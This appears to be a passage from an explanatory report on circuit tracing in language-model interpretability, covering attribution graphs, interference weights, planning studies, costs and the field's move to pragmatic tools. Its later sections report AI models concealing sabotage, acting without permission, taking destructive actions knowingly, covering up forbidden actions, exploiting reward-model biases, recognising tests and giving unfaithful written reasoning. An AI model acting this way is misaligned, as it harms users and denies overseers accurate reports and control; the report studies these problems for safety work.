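Here aₛ and aₜ are the two activations, and E is the average over a large sample of tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the target is strongly active. Suppose the target is active on two tokens, at strengths 2 and 4, and the source has activations of 3 and 6 there. The fraction is (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) / (2 + 4) = 5. With invented virtual weights, three connections might compare like this:

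| Connection | Virtual weight | Source's weighted average | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source supports target | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Features never active together by chance | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Source always switches target off | −8 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA removes the interference in the second row, but it also removes the inhibition in the third, which may be essential to the model's behaviour. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features. If that suppression were always complete, the connection's TWERA score would be zero. Where it is only partial, the score is negative but understates the effect.

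Ranking the game feature's connections by TWERA brought up many more that made sense, but it also gave high scores to some pairs with tiny virtual weights because the two features are often active together. A high TWERA score can therefore reflect a correlation in the text more than a strong connection in the transcoder.

### Measuring interference in a one-layer model

Co-activation is only indirect evidence that a weight matters. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, small enough to test individual weights directly. They described its MLP layer with 4,096 transcoder features and calculated all of the virtual weights, about 331 million, between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

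They measured two properties of these weights. A weight's helpfulness is how much the model's prediction loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)]

The vector a holds the weight's contribution to each logit, and Varₚ is the variance of those contributions, weighted by each token's probability p. The variance is zero if a weight raises every logit equally, and close to zero if it raises only the logit of a token that the rest of the model has already made very unlikely.

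One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model must predict a final "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to the output promotes "utions" instead. That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths outweigh it. When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "E" rose to second place.

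This is direct evidence of interference in a trained model. It doesn't depend on the transcoder, because both ends of the connection are tokens. But large weights aren't always misleading. For a feature active on Chinese text, the largest weights promoted pieces of Chinese characters and were helpful.

Removing the 70 per cent of weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the prediction loss by only about 0.01 nats, from roughly 3.3 at the end of training. Removing 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1 nats. But the remaining 15 per cent is still about 50 million weights, though the model has only 2.9 million parameters. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average. The researchers estimate that 2.4 per cent of the weights, or about 8 million, would be enough to keep 90 per cent of the total benefit, if removing many weights at once has no unexpected effects.

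A perfect filter for interference would therefore still leave far too much to read, even in this tiny model. Turner and colleagues think the solution is better units rather than a better filter. For example, the model may treat all tokens that end a word alike, and describing it in terms of such groups would take fewer weights.

Their study also shows that researchers can misunderstand when a feature activates if they look only at the inputs that excite it and ignore those that inhibit it. One feature was active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights came from token positions. Another path through attention almost cancelled those weights. The feature's most effective weights included strong negative ones from other kinds of white space, which stopped it from activating in the wrong places.

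### One concept, many features

Comparing graphs across prompts is also difficult because a transcoder may use different features for what looks like the same step. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promotes "during" was active on only some of the prompts, perhaps because each represents a different reason for using the word. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it got worse as the dictionaries grew.

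Suppose one such feature is active on the first six prompts and another on the last six. Graphs from different halves would then share no "during" node, even if the original model does the same thing on all twelve. A related problem, feature absorption, leaves gaps in general features. A feature for American cities might stay inactive on New York and Los Angeles because each has its own feature. A researcher who traced a prompt about New York could then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use a general representation of American cities on that prompt.

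Smaller dictionaries have more general features but capture less of the model's computation. Grouping similar features by hand restores the common step, but it assumes that the features do the same job, which the comparison is partly meant to test.

Pruning makes graphs look even more different. Lindsey and colleagues compared how Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had labelled as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Feature splitting can also make a shared mechanism appear as different features, so they treat the amount of generalisation they detect as a lower bound.

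Researchers can look for a common core in the graphs from a larger set of prompts. Palit and colleagues built graphs for concepts such as toxicity, using 100 prompts per concept. The graphs differed at the periphery, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times more often than a random feature. The graphs therefore overlap more than chance would explain, but the core may not be present in every graph. For example, a feature found in 12 of 100 graphs would be six times as common as one found in two.

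### Following rhyme planning from Haiku to Qwen

Claims that a model plans ahead are a good test of how far a mechanism extends, because researchers have looked for the same behaviour in other models. In the original case, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that opened with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," by writing "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the line break before the second line, although they had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

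These features also influenced the words in between. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording to suit "habit". The researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words. The researchers describe their case studies as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in some contexts but not how common it is.

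Hanna and Ameisen turned this finding into a definition of planning with two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word somewhere after the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for the planned word. For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to produce "Austin" later. That would be only forward planning, because the model would write "is" next whether or not it knew the capital.

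Both conditions require causation because a model's internal activity can often predict a later word without determining it. In one experiment, simple classifiers could predict fairly well which animal some models would introduce in the next sentence of a story. But when Hanna and Ameisen copied the activity at the end of one prompt into a second prompt, the model switched to the first prompt's animal less than 10 per cent of the time.

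They then traced five Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Three of their tasks test planning over a very short distance, because the model has to choose a small word that agrees with the word after it.

| Task | Models up to 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An" before words like "accountant" | Two smallest always chose "a"; 4 billion sometimes chose "an" | Better, but unreliable | Right more than 80% of the time |
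| "Is" before "1", rather than "are" | Mostly failed | Always right | Always right |
| Spanish "la", rather than "el" | Improved with size, never above 60% | Never above 60% | Never above 60% |

The small models correctly computed that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". They failed on "is" because they lacked the link from the answer back to the verb.

On the English tasks, the graphs contained features for the planned word. Multiplying these features by five greatly increased the use of "an" on prompts where a model had failed, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying random features didn't help. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the planned word seems to act mainly through features that determine the article. This is backward planning, but only one word ahead. In Spanish, the models had few planning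 features and the interventions had little effect.

The results on couplets were mixed. The largest of the traced models rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which supports the idea that they plan ahead.

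To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from two versions of the second line, one written with the new rhyme strengthened and one without. They had the model finish each version while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the rhyme about equally often in both, so the words written with the new rhyme strengthened didn't set up that rhyme any better than the others.

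Haiku's behaviour in the carrot poem therefore didn't fully carry over to these models. The comparison isn't exact, because the interventions in Haiku targeted a specific word, while those in Qwen targeted a sound that many words share. A line needs less preparation if any of a dozen words could end it. In a minority of couplets, the larger Qwen models did have features for a specific upcoming word. Strengthening these in ordinary stories sometimes made the model write a fitting phrase, such as "in the night".

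Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning in these models is piecemeal. The circuits often have a similar structure, in which features for a planned word activate features that promote the words before it. But a model may have such a circuit for choosing "an" and not for writing couplets, so finding one planning circuit is weak evidence that the same model plans on another task.

They studied only one family of models, to focus on the effects of scale, and note that a lack of transcoders for similarly capable models hinders comparisons across families. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes tests that don't need transcoders. The researchers add a vector to the residual stream at an early position and measure whether a rhyme or an answer changes several tokens later. They applied the tests to Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model and pair of alternatives,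 they used the layer and position where the vector worked best. The results therefore indicate how strongly early activity can influence a later word, but not which steps connect the two.

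## What tracing a deployed model costs and yields

Every model needs its own transcoders, so the first cost of circuit tracing comes before anyone has drawn a graph. Ameisen and colleagues estimate what it would take to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
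| Arithmetic operations | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| Hours on one Nvidia H100 chip | about 210 | about 3,844 |

The larger CLT needs 18 times as much compute. It has 2.5 times as many features and trains on three times as many tokens, which accounts for a factor of 7.5. The rest comes from the model being traced, because a wider residual stream makes each decoder vector longer and more layers mean that each feature needs more decoder vectors.

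These estimates assume that the chips run at half their peak speed, and a real run can take more chip-hours. Draye and colleagues' CLT for Llama 3.2 1B took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours. Scaling the Gemma 2 2B estimate down to the same number of features and tokens gives about 33 chip-hours, and adjusting for the smaller model would lower that further.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's CLT had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens. If Haiku had the same width and number of layers as Gemma 2 9B, the same calculation would give roughly 123,000 chip-hours, or a month on 170 chips. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's size, so this estimate is rough. Once the developer has trained a CLT for a model, it can trace any number of prompts, but it has to train another CLT for the next model.

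### Hours of reading

Building a graph takes little compute by comparison. Hanna and Ameisen needed a minute or two per graph for a model with 14 billion parameters. The compute still adds up over many prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues limited their evaluation to 260 graphs.

The time people spend reading graphs is harder to reduce. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Checking that picture with interventions takes longer. At one to two hours per graph, one person would need between 6 and 13 working weeks just to read 260 graphs.

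Lindsey and colleagues think tracing is worth the time compared with guessing a mechanism and designing an experiment to test it. Each wrong guess requires another experiment, and some of the mechanisms they found would have been hard to guess. Researchers can use a graph to find candidate mechanisms without starting from a hypothesis.

An attribution graph often suggests nothing useful. The researchers' impression is that they got "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they chose, though they say the share is difficult to quantify precisely. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so this doesn't mean the researchers could explain a quarter of Haiku's behaviour. If failed graphs took as long to read as successful ones, each success would take four to eight hours of reading. The true time is probably lower, since a reader can quickly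 give up on a graph full of error nodes.

The low yield matters most when a search finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model contains some dangerous computation, and that tracing would reveal it a quarter of the time if it existed. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is still about 16 per cent (0.15 / 0.95). Lindsey and colleagues likewise warn against exaggerating the method's readiness for safety audits, and say that a clean result would justify only a "very modest update" towards thinking a model safe.

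### Long texts, written reasoning and agents

The number of active features grows with the length of the text. At Haiku's average of 235 per token, a 10,000-token record of an agent's work would have about 2.35 million, and a full graph needs a backward pass for each one. The *circuit-tracer* library's default limit of 7,500 feature nodes would cover 0.3 per cent of them. Building the graph adaptively, starting from the most influential features, makes such a text manageable but leaves nearly all of its active features unexamined.

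The other problem is deciding what to trace, and more compute wouldn't solve it. If an agent deletes a file it should have kept, the token that names the file may follow almost automatically from a plan the agent wrote several hundred tokens earlier. A graph for that token would lead back to the words of the plan and stop there, because token nodes have no inputs, even when the model wrote the tokens itself. Explaining the plan takes another graph, and the researcher has to work out which of the plan's words committed the agent to deleting that file.

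Tracing a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, raises the same difficulty. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to detect reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. They judged that graphs of whole reasoning traces would take too much computation and be too detailed, so they trace a few selected tokens in each sentence.

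To select them, they first discard the tokens about which the model was least uncertain. They then replace each remaining token with an alternative, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the sentence's meaning and the model's later predictions change. These two changes make up the token's necessity score. The final ranking uses:

importance = necessity × (1 + β × uncertainty)

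Necessity and uncertainty both run from 0 to 1, and β sets the weight given to uncertainty. With β = 1, a token with a necessity of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 1.2, which ranks it above a token with a necessity of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 1, which scores 1.0. The method traces back from the last selected token in the sentence and includes only features at the selected positions.

A neural network then compresses each sentence's graph into a vector. Shen and colleagues compare the sequence of these vectors with the sequence of the model's average internal states on each sentence, and treat a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. On four datasets, this method detected unfaithful reasoning better than earlier methods and used less computation than building full circuits.

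These shortcuts limit what the method can explain. If the model copied a decisive number with near certainty, the first filter would probably discard it, and the graph couldn't show it. The final score also doesn't identify which written step the model failed to use, though a single well-placed graph sometimes can. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, Haiku already had a target answer when it began its written reasoning. The graph showed that the model worked backwards from that answer and invented an intermediate result that would lead to it.

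In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which experts process each token, and an attribution graph can hide that choice. A transcoder that imitates the whole layer has to reproduce both the routing and the experts' computation, so its features may not show which experts were used. Goodfire has instead traced the neurons inside the chosen experts, which keeps the experts visible in the graph. Cammarata reports that neurons are about as readable in these models as in dense models, including in Kimi K3, one of the largest models examined. Reading an expert's neurons still doesn't explain why the router chose that expert.

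### Having software read the graphs

Birardi and Paulo automate the labelling using a method they call probe prompting. A language model writes four or five variations on the original prompt, and fixed rules label each feature according to where it is active across them. One feature in the Dallas graph seemed to respond to the word "is". In the variations, it was also active on "the" and "as", and the next word was "capital" each time. The rules therefore labelled it as a feature that promotes "capital".

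The Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B had 1,182 features, and the method sorted 458 of them into eight groups. A human-made version on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five groups.

| | Features grouped | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | 458 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Human | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Only grouped features raise these scores, so a method that groups 437 more features should score higher whether or not its labels are right. The swaps into Texas are a better check, and the automatic and human labels did about equally well on them. But in both cases the features for the other states came from the automatic method, because nobody had labelled those graphs by hand. The automatic method also depends on prompts whose concepts are easy to vary, such as a city and its state. It isn't obvious what the equivalent variations would be for a graph about deception.

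In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found human labels generally more reliable than automatic ones, and no clustering method they tried produced all the groups they needed. In 2026, Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons, and these predicted well when a neuron would be active. The agents remove much of the work of labelling, but the prediction test covers only one neuron at a time. An agent could describe every node in a graph correctly and still be wrong about how the nodes together produced the answer.

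### Uses on released models

Anthropic used attribution graphs before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes three "practical tools for investigating model behavior": attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The case studies covered behaviour such as misreporting tool results and unexpectedly switching languages.

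Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely as its predecessor overall, but was better at concealing sabotage and sometimes acted without permission when using a computer. It drew on automated audits of thousands of transcripts, a review of the training data, and reports from people who used the model before its release. The card is therefore good evidence that Anthropic found attribution graphs practical enough to use on a new model, but only weak evidence that its overall conclusion depended on them.

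Claude Mythos 5, a later model, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Active features or a probe could support this claim about what the model represented, but testing whether the awareness affected the actions requires a trace or an intervention.

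Anthropic's investigation of wrong answers after harmful requests has clearer causal support, because suppressing a single feature restored most of the accuracy Haiku had lost. The researchers could also measure success easily because each multiple-choice question had one correct answer, whereas most misbehaviour by agents has no such simple measure.

Lindsey and colleagues give another example of what a graph can add. Researchers had deliberately trained a model to produce responses that flawed reward models, the programs that score responses during training, would rate highly. One flaw was supposedly that they gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph contained a path from features for reward-model biases, as expected, but stronger paths came from ordinary recipe features. Training had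 evidently also taught the model to recommend chocolate without relying on the bias features.

Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the weaker path mattered too. A tool that detected only the bias features would have missed the direct habit. However, the researchers knew about the chocolate bias beforehand, so the case doesn't show that tracing would uncover an unknown problem.

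### Reading concepts without tracing them

Researchers can answer some of the same questions with tools that need less compute. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts a model represents at a middle layer as a list of tokens. To build it, researchers measure how small changes at that layer affect the model's later state, average the results over many positions in many texts, and store the average as a single matrix. Applying the lens then takes little more than multiplying the residual stream by that matrix, and requires no transcoder.

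The average is less useful when some positions contribute mostly noise. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts a layer's internal states into clusters and fits a separate matrix to each. It then combines these into what is still one matrix per layer, using learned weights that mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

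On the Dallas prompt, such a lens might list "Texas" at a middle layer, which would suggest that the model represents the state before it answers. It wouldn't show whether "Dallas" led to "Texas", whether the answer depended on "Texas", or whether the model also used a shortcut. A researcher could test for that dependence by changing the representation of "Texas", but the steps in between would remain unknown.

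### Whether full decomposition is worth pursuing

The largest interpretability teams have moved towards questions they can answer with tools like this. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team would instead work directly on problems it considered critical to the safe development of artificial general intelligence, choose those where it had an advantage over other researchers, and measure progress by experiment.

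In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make its behaviour in tests a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal representations of this awareness and repeated its behavioural audits. This method requires a direction in the model's internal activity and a way to suppress it, but not an understanding of how the model works out that it is being tested.

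Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had historically aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgent needs. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can catch less by reading what it writes. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Circuit tracing fails on three prompts out of four, so an investigator with a week to explain an incident can't rely on it.

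Neither announcement shows that full decomposition is impossible, and Anthropic hasn't abandoned it. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), its researchers still described reading a network like a computer program as an ambitious hope. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues had already called their method a stepping stone and doubted that CLTs were the best long-term way to describe a model.

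Cammarata, of Goodfire, thinks the outlook has improved. Cammarata argues that researchers turned to trained dictionaries because they misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. Cammarata found that at least 99 per cent of last-layer neurons made sense once the network had later improvements to the architecture, with its size and training data unchanged.

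Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion about language models to how neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a new model without first training a transcoder, which takes thousands of chip-hours. They would still have too much to read, because a large Gemma model needs thousands of neurons per layer on each token to keep its performance nearly intact. Cammarata proposes having AI agents run the experiments at a scale no human team could match. That would weaken the practical objection to full decomposition, which is largely about the hours it takes. But published tests of such agents have mostly covered descriptions of single neurons, and explaining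 why a model took a particular action is a much larger task.
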